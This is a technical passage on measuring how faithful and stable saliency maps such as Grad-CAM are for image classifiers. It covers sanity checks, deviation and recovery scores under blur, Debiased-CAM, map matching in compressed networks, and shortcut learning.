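Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test rewards noise. Their argument uses the part of SSIM that contains the covariance between two maps. Take a patch of the trained network's map $P$ and the same patch of the randomised network's map $Q$, hold their averages fixed, and assume that their expected covariance is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

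$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2+c_2}$$

This bound is normally tiny because $c_2$ is small. For example, it is 0.011 when $c_2=0.0009$, a common setting for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and each map has a variance of 0.04.

A map of random numbers, independent of the image and the network, has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so it gets the best possible expected result on the randomisation test while explaining nothing. Rescaling the maps doesn't prevent this. If negative covariances are allowed, random maps may no longer be strictly the best, but their scores remain very small. Binder and colleagues think this is why plain gradients do so well on the test, since gradients in ReLU networks behave rather like noise.

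In a study of degraded photographs, noise has the opposite effect on a method's reputation, because there a low score counts as deviation. Suppose that an explanation method returns a fixed pattern with variance $v_s$ plus fresh, independent noise with variance $v_n$ every time it runs. If blur leaves the pattern completely unchanged, the PCC between the clean and blurred maps is still only about

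$$r=\frac{v_s}{v_s+v_n}$$

With equal variances this is 0.5. A reader would conclude that blur had seriously changed the explanation, although it had changed nothing.

A researcher can measure this noise by scoring two maps of the same clean photograph against each other, each made with a different seed of the explanation method, as Bansal and colleagues did for LIME. Grad-CAM has no seed, so the second map can instead come from a copy of the photograph with an invisible change to its pixels. Noise also lowers the retraining baseline, so comparing each method with its own floor and ceiling corrects for much of the problem, while ranking a smooth method and a noisy one by their raw scores does not.

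Binder and colleagues also explain why a good map should keep some similarity after randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the lower ones still work as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no signal from it reaches the layers above, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and the activations in one are at least ten times as high as those in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the chance that both groups contribute positive totals and the weaker group's total is larger is at most about 3%. Some architectures, such as ResNet, also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer's random weights.

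To set a floor for the correlation between maps, the researcher should randomise the whole network, because any layers left trained can still influence the map. *FedXCrop* (2026) compared maps from a crop-disease classifier on 40 images. After it randomised the classifier's final layer and the last block of features, SmoothGrad's rank correlation with the original maps was 0.81, against 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned, but most of the network was still trained when these correlations were measured. With every layer randomised, the correlations were much closer, at 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

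Binder and colleagues suggest fixing the test either by scoring only the parts of the image to which the unrandomised layers respond, or by leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that both fixes are hard to define in general and may need adapting to each architecture. They advise using the test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have an effect, and never to rank methods that pass it.

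### From single images to a dataset

Explanation methods with the same average score can differ widely in how they perform on individual images. Suppose two methods each produce maps for the same ten photographs, before and after blurring, and the PCC between the two sets of maps averages 0.8 for both methods. Method A has a PCC of 0.75 on five photographs and 0.85 on the other five, while Method B has a PCC of 1 on eight photographs and 0 on two.

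| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | five at 0.75, five at 0.85 | eight at 1.00, two at 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lowest score | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Photographs below a floor of 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 1.00 |

A plot with one dot per photograph would show the difference at once. With hundreds of photographs, a histogram and the share of scores below the floor show the same thing. Real scores can also vary widely. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, agreement between retrained DenseNet161 models averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across images.

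The intervals in the table come from a bootstrap. A computer draws ten photographs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. Method B's interval is wide because a draw may include its two failures several times or not at all. Ten photographs are too few for an accurate interval, but they are enough to show that method B's mean is much less certain.

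When two methods use the same photographs, the researcher should subtract their scores photograph by photograph and bootstrap the differences. Some photographs are harder than others for every method, and subtracting removes much of that variation. The individual differences are also more useful than their average. Here the average is zero, but method B is ahead by 0.15 to 0.25 on eight photographs and behind by 0.75 to 0.85 on two. Valerio and Ticona compared their classifiers' accuracy in this paired way with 10,000 resamples, and repeated the analysis with near-duplicate photographs kept together. Blurred copies of one photograph should also be kept together, because fifty photographs at eight blur levels give 400 scores but only 50 independent photographs.

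The scores also need to be separated by whether the prediction changed. Suppose that blur changed the label of exactly the two photographs on which method B failed. Method A's high scores on those two may then be the fault, because the classifier's answer had changed. On the other eight, method B preserved its maps perfectly and method A did not. Valerio and Ticona made maps only for photographs that all six of their classifiers labelled correctly. That was sensible for comparing classifiers, but the same rule in a study of blur would discard many of the photographs that blur affected most. Reporting scores for both groups, with the number of photographs in each, keeps those photographs in the study.

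The retraining baseline needs its own interval. Resampling photographs covers only part of the baseline's uncertainty, because the baseline also depends on which networks are used. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network can lower nine scores at once. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole networks as well as photographs, leaving out any pair that matches a network with itself. This is still necessary when a summary statistic is stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that the correlations it calculates from saliency maps were stable across training seeds, but noted that the maps themselves can vary.

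## Measuring deviation and recovery on degraded images

Once researchers know the floor, ceiling and uncertainty of their scores, they can measure how much degradation changes a classifier's saliency maps and how much of that change a correction, such as retraining on degraded images, reverses. The Fish photograph gave three scores for a single image. A proper measurement needs many images and enough levels of degradation to show where the maps start to change.

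### Deviation curves

The researcher takes clean test photographs that no model saw in training and makes copies of each at several levels of blur, colour shift or darkness. The ordinary model's map of each clean photograph is the reference. Every model produces a map for every copy, always for the same class. The researcher scores each map against the reference and records whether the model's prediction was right. Averaging over the photographs at each level gives each model one curve for agreement with the reference and one for accuracy. CAM deviation is the fall in the agreement curve.

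Here are invented results for an ordinary classifier and a corrected one, with agreement measured by PCC and a retraining baseline of 0.90:

| Blur level σ | Ordinary: agreement | Ordinary: accuracy | Corrected: agreement | Corrected: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 92% | 0.87 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 32 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.55 | 70% |

In the first row, the corrected model's 0.88 does not indicate damage, because it is close to the retraining baseline and the ordinary model is being compared with itself. At σ = 16, the ordinary model still labels three quarters of the photographs correctly, but its agreement has halved, so plotting only accuracy would understate how much the maps had changed. As in the previous section, the researcher should also plot agreement separately for photographs whose predicted label stayed the same and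 those whose label changed.

Blur levels are hard to compare between studies. Zhang and colleagues enlarged or shrank their object photographs to at most 1000 × 1000 pixels before blurring them. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, σ = 3.6 would blur the scene as much as σ = 16 does on one 1000 pixels wide. Zhukov and colleagues list blur levels up to σ = 6, but they averaged each pixel over a window of at most 11 × 11 pixels, which limits the effective standard deviation to about 3.2. Plotting accuracy beside agreement helps because it shows how hard each level was for the classifier.

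Public benchmarks avoid some of this trouble by standardizing how images are corrupted. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which *AR2* uses, apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each, producing 75 variants of every test image.

Zhukov and colleagues tried to reduce the whole curve to one number by dividing the change in the map by the change in the image:

$$L_x=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

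Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is a distorted copy, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are their maps. The double bars denote the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A small value means the map changed little relative to the amount of distortion.

The ratio can fall even when the map changes more, because its denominator, the change in the pixels, also grows. If mild blur changes the pixels by 100 units and the map by 5, while strong blur changes them by 400 and 8, the ratio falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so the map looks more stable under strong blur although it changed more. Zhukov and colleagues found that the ratio generally levelled off as distortion increased, and they took this as the behaviour of a sound explanation method. It may partly reflect scaling, since two maps with values between 0 and 1 can differ only by a limited amount.

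They also found that the ratio mostly correlated positively with the maps' agreement with human gaze, and concluded that it could replace gaze data. That conclusion is doubtful because a higher ratio means a less stable map under their formula. For Grad-CAM under brightness shifts, the correlation with the gaze PCC was about zero (−0.01) on images that kept their label. A curve of agreement against level is easier to interpret than this ratio and leaves out less information.

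### Recovery

Recovery is the share of the lost agreement that a correction restores:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{corrected}}-s_{\text{biased}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three scores are averages at one level of degradation. A recovery of 0 means the correction had no effect, 1 means it restored the score to the ceiling, and a negative value means it made the maps worse. For the invented classifier at σ = 16, recovery is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 75%. At σ = 32 the raw gain is larger, 0.35 instead of 0.30, but recovery is only 50% because the blur had done more damage.

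Papers often report how many times larger one method's gain is than another's. This can mislead badly. In both rows below, debiasing gains six times as much as fine-tuning:

| Ordinary | Fine-tuned | Debiased | Ratio of gains | Recovery, fine-tuned | Recovery, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 6 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 6 | 1% | 9% |

The first correction nearly solves the problem, while the second has little effect. The ratio also grows without limit as the weaker method's gain approaches zero. Percentage improvements have a similar fault, because rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and from 0.30 to 0.90 are both 200%. A percentage improvement has no sensible meaning when the starting score is negative, like the Fish photograph's −0.314.

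Recovery is unreliable where the degradation had little effect on the score. If the biased score is 0.88 and the ceiling is 0.90, a rise of 0.01 counts as 50% recovery. In the first row of the invented results, the ordinary model scores above the ceiling, so the formula gives a meaningless 120%. The researcher should therefore leave out levels where the deviation is no larger than the uncertainty. The researcher should also calculate recovery from the average scores instead of averaging the recoveries of single photographs, because some of those will have denominators close to zero.

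Recovery also depends on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 0.90 to 1 lowers recovery at σ = 16 from 75% to 60%, so papers should report recovery with the ceiling and the raw scores.

### How Debiased-CAM retrains the classifier

The usual remedy for poor accuracy on blurred photographs is fine-tuning, which continues training the classifier on blurred photographs with their correct labels. Nothing in that training pushes the classifier's maps towards the clean maps. Zhang and colleagues' method, Debiased-CAM, also trains the classifier to bring its maps closer to the clean ones.

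One method first trains an ordinary network on clean photographs and computes its saliency map for each one. It then degrades the photographs and trains a second network to predict the correct label for each degraded copy and reproduce the map of the clean original. Nobody has to draw the target maps, but the method assumes that the ordinary network's maps of clean photographs are correct.

In its full form, training minimises a loss with three terms:

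$$L=L_y(y,\hat y)+\omega_M\,L_M(\widetilde M,\widehat M)+\omega_b\,L_b(b,\hat b)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions $\hat y$ of the label $y$. In the classification tasks it is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The second is the mean squared error between the clean map $\widetilde M$ and the second network's map $\widehat M$. The third is the squared error between the predicted degradation level $\hat b$ and the actual level $b$. The constants $\omega_M$ and $\omega_b$ weight the second and third terms.

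Software normally computes Grad-CAM after training, outside the network. To train on the map, Zhang and colleagues build the calculation into the network as three extra layers with no trainable weights. Backpropagation can then calculate how a small change to any trainable weight elsewhere in the network would alter the error in the map. A second input sets the class the map should explain, which is the correct class during training and whichever class the user picks afterwards. The map still comes from the network's own activations and gradients rather than from a separate part of the network.

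Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that adds the map error to the classification loss as a constant, so no gradient from it reaches the weights. This improved both accuracy and agreement, but by less than the version with the gradient. Because the constant can't guide changes to the maps, the improvement may have come mostly from training on the degraded photographs.

The model can be trained for a single level of degradation or for many. The many-level version receives each photograph at a random level between zero and the maximum, and the third loss term trains it to recognise that level. This makes it much more practical, because the exact σ of a blurred photograph is usually unknown.

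### Five simulation studies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of degradation and several tasks:

| Study | Dataset | Task | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ImageNette, 13,395 photographs from ten ImageNet classes | Name the object | Blur |
| 2 | NTCIR-12, 44,902 photographs from wearable cameras | Name the wearer's activity | Blur |
| 3 | COCO, 123,287 photographs with captions | Write a caption | Blur |
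| 4 | NTCIR-12 again | Name the wearer's activity | Colour shift towards orange or blue |
| 5 | Transient Attributes, 4,584 outdoor photographs | Recognise attributes such as "snowy" or "sunny" | Darkness, from day to night |

All five studies used Inception v3, pretrained on ImageNet, as the base network. For captions, a second network turned Inception's output into sentences. In every study, agreement with the clean map fell as degradation increased, and it fell least for the debiased models. These models, which were trained on the maps, also predicted more accurately than the ordinary model on degraded photographs.

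On ImageNette, the debiased model improved agreement up to 6.03 times as much as fine-tuning did, and prediction performance up to 2.33 times as much. The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits classes of unequal size better than accuracy does. These figures came from models trained for a single blur level, but the many-level model did only slightly worse.

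The objection above applies to the number 6.03, which would be the same for a large recovery and a tiny one. "Up to" also means that it comes from the most favourable blur level. The plotted curves are better evidence because they show the whole range. Zhang and colleagues didn't give a retraining baseline, so readers have to assume a ceiling to calculate recovery from the curves. For the ImageNette study, a baseline would involve retraining only the last two blocks of Inception v3, as Zhang and colleagues did.

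The wearable-camera photographs are a more realistic case, because camera movement often blurs them and owners may blur them deliberately to protect bystanders. Fine-tuning improved agreement on these photographs by less than 44%, while debiasing improved it by up to 229%. Zhang and colleagues repeated this study with three other networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, and found the same pattern. The networks newer than VGG16 performed about equally well at the task but differed more in agreement, so a network's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how steady its maps are.

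The captioning study reports almost the same maximum improvement, 224%, but this was probably a much smaller success. Agreement was low for all the models, even the ordinary model at σ = 1, so a large percentage improvement could still leave the maps poor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakened as it passed back through the caption generator's many steps.

Colour shifts changed the maps less than blur did. Orange shifts changed them more than blue ones, partly because an orange shift of the same size in kelvin alters the pixel values more. Fine-tuning lowered agreement, so its recovery was negative. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed this, because prediction performance stayed about the same as the ordinary model's. The debiased model improved both agreement and prediction performance, and the version trained on many levels even predicted better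 on photographs with no colour shift.

In the last study, every model's maps differed more from the daytime maps as the scene darkened. Daylight is only a baseline chosen by convention, so part of this difference could be a reasonable response to a scene that looks different at night.

### What people made of the maps

Two user studies tested whether people would notice the difference. They used the clean, biased and debiased maps of ten ImageNette photographs, at no blur, weak blur (σ = 16) and strong blur (σ = 32). The debiased maps came from the many-level model.

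In the first study, 32 people saw each photograph unblurred and marked the cells of a 5 × 5 grid that mattered most for its label. They then saw the photograph at a randomly chosen blur level with all three maps side by side, in random order, and rated how well each map represented the label. Zhang and colleagues correlated each map with the marked cells and expressed the results as a percentage of the clean map's correlation. Biased maps reached 21.3% to 43.7%, and debiased maps 69.4% to 79.0%.

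If the lower figure in each range belongs to the stronger blur, debiasing recovered a little over 60% of the lost similarity at both levels, where matching the clean map counts as full recovery. The ratings are consistent with this. On blurred photographs, the clean maps averaged 7.83 out of 10, the debiased maps between 6.00 and 7.21, and the biased maps between 3.05 and 4.98. These differences are large compared with their standard errors, which were below 0.3. Some participants noticed that debiasing made the maps slightly worse when there was no blur. One gave the debiased map of a church a lower rating because it put less weight on the leftmost cross on the roof.

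The second study tested whether the maps helped people perform a task. Each of 155 participants saw seven photographs, each with the classifier's label and one of the three maps, and divided 100 points among the possible labels according to how likely they thought each one was. They rated the map, saw the photograph unblurred, and rated the map again.

At weak blur, people chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with biased maps and 9.5% with debiased maps. Their confidence in the correct label rose from 75.4% to 82.8%. At strong blur, the maps made no clear difference to the labels. Without blur, people were right 99% of the time with either map.

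The evidence for the halved error rate is weak. The study had 1,085 trials spread over nine conditions, or about 120 in each, so the two rates correspond to roughly 22 and 11 wrong labels. The difference of 8.7 percentage points is slightly less than twice its standard error, if the two groups of trials are independent. The overall test of whether map type affected correctness gave p = .0428, which is not significant at the p < .001 threshold Zhang and colleagues had set because they were making many comparisons. They also did not find the significant interaction between blur level and map type that they would need to show that the maps help at weak blur in particular.

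The evidence on how helpful people found the maps is much stronger. At weak blur, before seeing the sharp photograph, participants rated the debiased maps 1.56 and the biased maps 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3. At strong blur, the ratings were 0.60 and −0.49, although the debiased maps did not improve participants' labels at that level.

The choice of photographs limits both studies. Zhang and colleagues picked ten photographs, one per class. For each, the clean map had to represent the label well, the biased map at strong blur had to visibly mark something irrelevant, and the debiased map had to look like something between the two. When they checked the maps' PCCs against the first simulation study, the debiased maps' were typical and the biased maps' were slightly lower than typical. This selection is reasonable for testing whether people can see a deviation when there is one, but the average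 photograph probably shows a smaller difference than these ten did. In the first study, the effect of map type also varied significantly between photographs, so ten is a small sample.

The maps in the second study always explained the correct label, even where blur had changed the network's prediction. Participants could have done well by trusting the label on the screen, and some probably trusted it. Zhang and colleagues chose the strongly blurred photographs so that about half the people in a pilot could not recognise them, yet participants in the main study labelled about 80% correctly. The study therefore can't show whether a debiased map would help someone catch a wrong label or make that label more convincing. Zhang and colleagues write that they were not studying the use of maps to find model errors.

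### Other corruptions

Zhang and colleagues tried further kinds of degradation in pilot studies. Snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, image noise and JPEG compression only a little, and changes in brightness or contrast hardly at all. Zhukov and colleagues, however, got their most erratic results from brightness. The two findings need not conflict, because a corruption's effect on the maps depends on its level, and Zhukov and colleagues shifted brightness by up to about 200 on a scale of 255, which turns much of a photograph plain white or black.

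*AR2* trains on maps in a similar way to Debiased-CAM, but alternates between two steps. One step aligns the maps and the other is ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the original network supplies the reference maps, and the network under repair has to match them on both the clean and the corrupted version of each image:

$$L_{\text{CAM}}=\sum_{c}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x),M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x'),M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

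Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $\alpha$ a constant. The sum covers the classes that the network ranks highest for either image, so it includes any class that the corruption has wrongly promoted. Matching the clean and corrupted maps directly to each other worked less well, perhaps because both maps can then drift away from the original together.

On CIFAR-10-C, the original network had a mean corruption error of 94.2 (the benchmark's main score, where lower is better). Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 82.0, and adding the map step reduced it to 30.4. However, *AR2* trains a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions and scores each network on its own corruption, so a user would have to know which corruption had affected an image. It also shows the improvement in the maps only through example pictures, without similarity scores. Its error rates are good evidence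 that aligning maps can make a classifier more robust, but they don't measure how much agreement between the maps was recovered.

Other recent studies keep the classifier fixed and compare explanation methods. *CF-CAM* (2025) adds noise at ten levels and plots the SSIM and MSE between the original and noisy maps. For Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++, two refinements of Grad-CAM, SSIM fell from about 0.8 to about 0.65 as the noise increased. Grad-CAM did worse than both, and the paper's own method, CF-CAM, did best.

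This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because shared empty background and smooth maps can both keep SSIM high under noise. Results from one setting also may not carry over to others. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) compares CAM methods under several types of noise on multiple architectures and datasets, partly to find out how much a map's stability depends on the dataset.

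### Compressed networks

The same measurement works when the network deteriorates instead of the photograph. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, studied networks that engineers shrink to run on small devices. One method is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's class scores. The large network's Grad-CAM map is the reference, and the degree of compression replaces the blur level.

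Park and colleagues distilled VGG16 into networks with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many filters per layer, using the VOC dataset. They then repeated the training with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the small network's map and the large one's. In the version below, they leave out randomly chosen filters when computing the maps for this term, so that the small network doesn't learn to imitate the maps only superficially. The scores are cosine similarities to the large network's map, and the last column applies the recovery formula with a ceiling of 1:

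| Filters per layer | Plain distillation | With map matching | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.705 | 0.859 | 52% |
| One quarter | 0.650 | 0.837 | 53% |
| One eighth | 0.563 | 0.842 | 64% |

With plain distillation, the maps deviated further from the reference as the network shrank, and matching recovered more than half of the lost similarity in each case. The true recovery is probably higher, because the calculation assumes a maximum similarity of 1, which two separately trained networks can't be expected to reach. The plain scores may also overstate how closely the small networks' maps match the reference. Grad-CAM maps have no negative cells, so their cosine similarity can't fall below zero, and even unrelated maps usually score above zero.

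Park and colleagues scored each network only on the images it classified correctly, because they expected maps for wrong predictions to break down anyway. Their results therefore show that the maps can change while the prediction stays right. But the set of images differed between networks, and the weaker networks probably had an easier set.

They also compared the maps with object masks, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a map's values separate the object from the background. For the smallest network, plain distillation scored 78.74 and map matching 88.06, against 88.79 for the large network. Map matching therefore recovered 93% of the gap between plain distillation and the large network. Agreement with the masks recovered more fully than agreement with the large network's map, which isn't surprising, because two maps can both lie on the object and still weight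 its parts differently. Some of the networks with half the filters scored slightly higher against the masks than the large network did, which would count as a recovery of more than 100%.

Map matching used only Grad-CAM during training, so Park and colleagues could check whether other explanation methods improved too. For the smallest network, the AUC for Excitation Backprop, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, rose from 76.31 to 82.31, compared with 84.14 for the large network. Two other methods of this type recovered between half and three quarters of the AUC they had lost. This check is useful for any correction that trains on maps, because if only the method used for training improved, that would suggest the network had merely learned to produce the right Grad-CAM map.

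Map matching made the smallest network's maps much more like the large network's, but its predictions recovered much less. The large network's mean average precision, a standard score for images that can have several labels, was 91.83. The smallest network scored 76.91 after plain distillation and 80.86 with map matching, which closed only 26% of the gap.

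## When the clean model's map is the wrong standard

CAM deviation and recovery both measure distance from the clean map, but a map can be close to the clean one and still misrepresent the classifier. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how inaccurate such a map can be.

### A model with two regions

Suppose that a classifier takes only two readings from a photograph. The reading $o$ is the amount of fine, fish-like detail in the object region, and $b$ is the amount of watery colour in the background. The score for "Fish" is the larger of the two:

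$$f(o,b)=\max(o,b)$$

In the sharp photograph $o=1$ and $b=0.6$, so the score is 1 and comes from the object. Blur removes most fine detail but hardly affects a broad area of colour, so in the blurred photograph $o=0.1$ and $b$ is still 0.6. The score is now 0.6 and comes from the background, so removing the object's remaining detail would not change it.

| Map offered for the blurred photograph | Object | Background | PCC with the clean map | True of the model? |
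|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region that the model used | 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| A copy of the clean map | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The accurate map gets the lowest possible score, −1, and the false map gets the highest, 1. The −1 is extreme because two-cell maps that vary at all can only score 1 or −1. On a nine-cell grid with one cell marked in each map, the accurate map would score −0.125, but the false map would still score 1.

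In user studies by Zhang and colleagues, participants rated the clean map the most truthful even for blurred photographs, although the classifier had produced it from the sharp version. They were rating how well the map represented the label, so their ratings measured plausibility.

For some classifiers, however, the clean map correctly describes the score for the blurred photograph. For example, $g(o,b)=\max(10\,o,\,b)$ amplifies the faint detail that survives the blur, so its score still comes from the object. Retraining on blurred photographs might turn a model like $f$ into one like $g$, but we can't conclude this from a high PCC without further assumptions.

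### Shortcuts in the clean model

A network can rely on the wrong thing even in a sharp photograph. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Debiased-CAM nonetheless treats the clean map as correct, and Zhang and colleagues call it a "good oracle".

Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

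Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heat-map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source.

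Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's support for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These interventions are the convincing part of the study because they test the classifier directly, without depending on LRP being right.

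The network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so other shapes needed padding at the borders, and around pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and a different kind of padding strongly changed its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heat-maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, their method for grouping a class's heat-maps by similarity, so that each group shows a different way of reaching the label.

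Suppose a CNN had learned to identify horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs, and a researcher blurred the photographs until the tag was unreadable. If the CNN then relied on the horse itself, its map would agree less with the clean map. Training a second network on the clean maps would shift that network's maps back towards the corner, and this would count as a success under the recovery formula.

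As a partial answer, Zhang and colleagues recommend that human labellers verify the clean maps. They suggest an interface for rating maps quickly, so that people would only have to select good examples rather than draw them. This would probably catch the source tag, but it might not catch the padding, which researchers looking for such faults overlooked. Selection also doesn't repair the classifier. If the labellers throw out every map that marks the tag, the remaining maps look good but still come from a classifier that uses the tag.

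### Errors in Grad-CAM itself

Even when the clean classifier uses the right features, Grad-CAM may mark the wrong ones. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace one such error to the step where Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

Take a single filter and three cells, for the fish, the man and the water. The filter's activations are $A=(2,4,4)$, and a final layer multiplies them by a separate weight for each cell, $w=(5,0,-2)$. The class score is

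$$5\times2+0\times4-2\times4=2$$

The fish raised the score, the man had no effect and the water lowered it. In this network, the gradient for each cell is its weight. Grad-CAM averages the three weights, which gives 1, and multiplies every activation by that average. The resulting map is (2, 4, 4), with the lowest value on the fish, the only cell that raised the score.

Draelos and Carin's own method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

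$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying matching cells. The result is (10, 0, −8), which is exactly what each cell added to the score. Draelos and Carin prove that this always holds at a network's last convolutional layer when a single fully connected layer follows it, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

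They also measured the error on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using two standard networks that they had altered to end in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was necessarily zero, because its map is identical to the true contributions. The experiment therefore shows that Grad-CAM's error occurs in trained networks, but the case for HiResCAM rests on the proof.

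Their crowdsourced comparison is more worrying for anyone who plans to check clean maps by eye. For each of 250 image-label pairs, five workers compared the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side without knowing which was which. In 18 of the 20 classes, they more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the labelled object. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlight over more of the object, which makes the map look better but less accurate. Human labellers could therefore easily approve Grad-CAM's errors. These errors can also make a sound model look bad. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM sometimes marked the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, where HiResCAM marked the lungs.

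In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the same weakness with a network that is blind to part of the image. In VGG16, they permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last activation maps to the rest of the network. The remaining rows still respond to some of the pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows (24%) have no effect on the output. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet images, against 71.5% without the blind area.

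They then made 100 test images by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another from the same class, so that the blind area contained an animal too. They made another 100 with an image generator. A correct map has nothing in the blind area, so they measured the error as the size of the map inside that area divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM's error averaged about 22%. This is better than the 49% a uniform map would get, but Grad-CAM still regularly marked animals that could not have affected the prediction. Of the eight CAM methods they tested, only HiResCAM had an error of zero.

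Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error appears before training, in a simple, randomly weighted network that ignores the lower half of the image. Each filter's averaged weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the weighted sum in any cell where the filters respond has an even chance of being positive. The ReLU step sets negative sums to zero, so the map is above zero on average wherever the filters respond, including in the ignored half.

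HiResCAM had a different fault in the same experiment. Its enlarged maps were blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture could not affect the prediction. The other 37% could influence it through cells higher up, but a reader of the map would conclude that it had no effect. A zero in a coarse map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignored those pixels, even when the method handles the gradients correctly.

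These errors probably have little effect on Debiased-CAM's main experiments. Many networks, including ResNet and GoogLeNet, have the architecture that the original CAM method required. In these networks, every cell of an activation map has the same gradient, and Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map. Inception v3, which Zhang and colleagues used throughout, normally has this architecture too. The errors are more likely to affect VGG16, on which they repeated one of their studies.

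### Other models that are just as accurate

The clean map comes from one training run. If another run would have produced an equally accurate network with a different map, the reference depends partly on chance, and a retrained network whose map differs from it is not necessarily faulty.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small ResNets on two image datasets. Within a pool, the networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training images, which neurons were randomly switched off during training, or all three. Accuracy hardly varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points when all three varied and the batch size was 32. They then measured how many of the top 5% to 25% of pixels were shared between the explanations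 from pairs of networks that gave an image the same label.

Apicella and colleagues conclude that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features even when they agree on the answer. A pool with many near-equal networks did not necessarily have more varied explanations, so the number of good solutions does not reliably predict how much their maps will differ. The study is limited as evidence about the clean map. Its four explanation methods included plain gradients and LRP but not Grad-CAM, and noisy methods lower the overlap between maps regardless of which features the networks use. Apicella and colleagues also warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

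Matching the predictions more closely does not remove the problem. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Müller and colleagues (2023) trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset, and the models' explanations still disagreed significantly. Spieker and colleagues also found significant disagreement between the explanations of models that predict a car's next action from a graph of the surrounding road users. These explanations rank the features of a graph, so the result is better evidence that the effect is common than of how large it is for saliency maps. The retraining baseline measures its size for a particular network.

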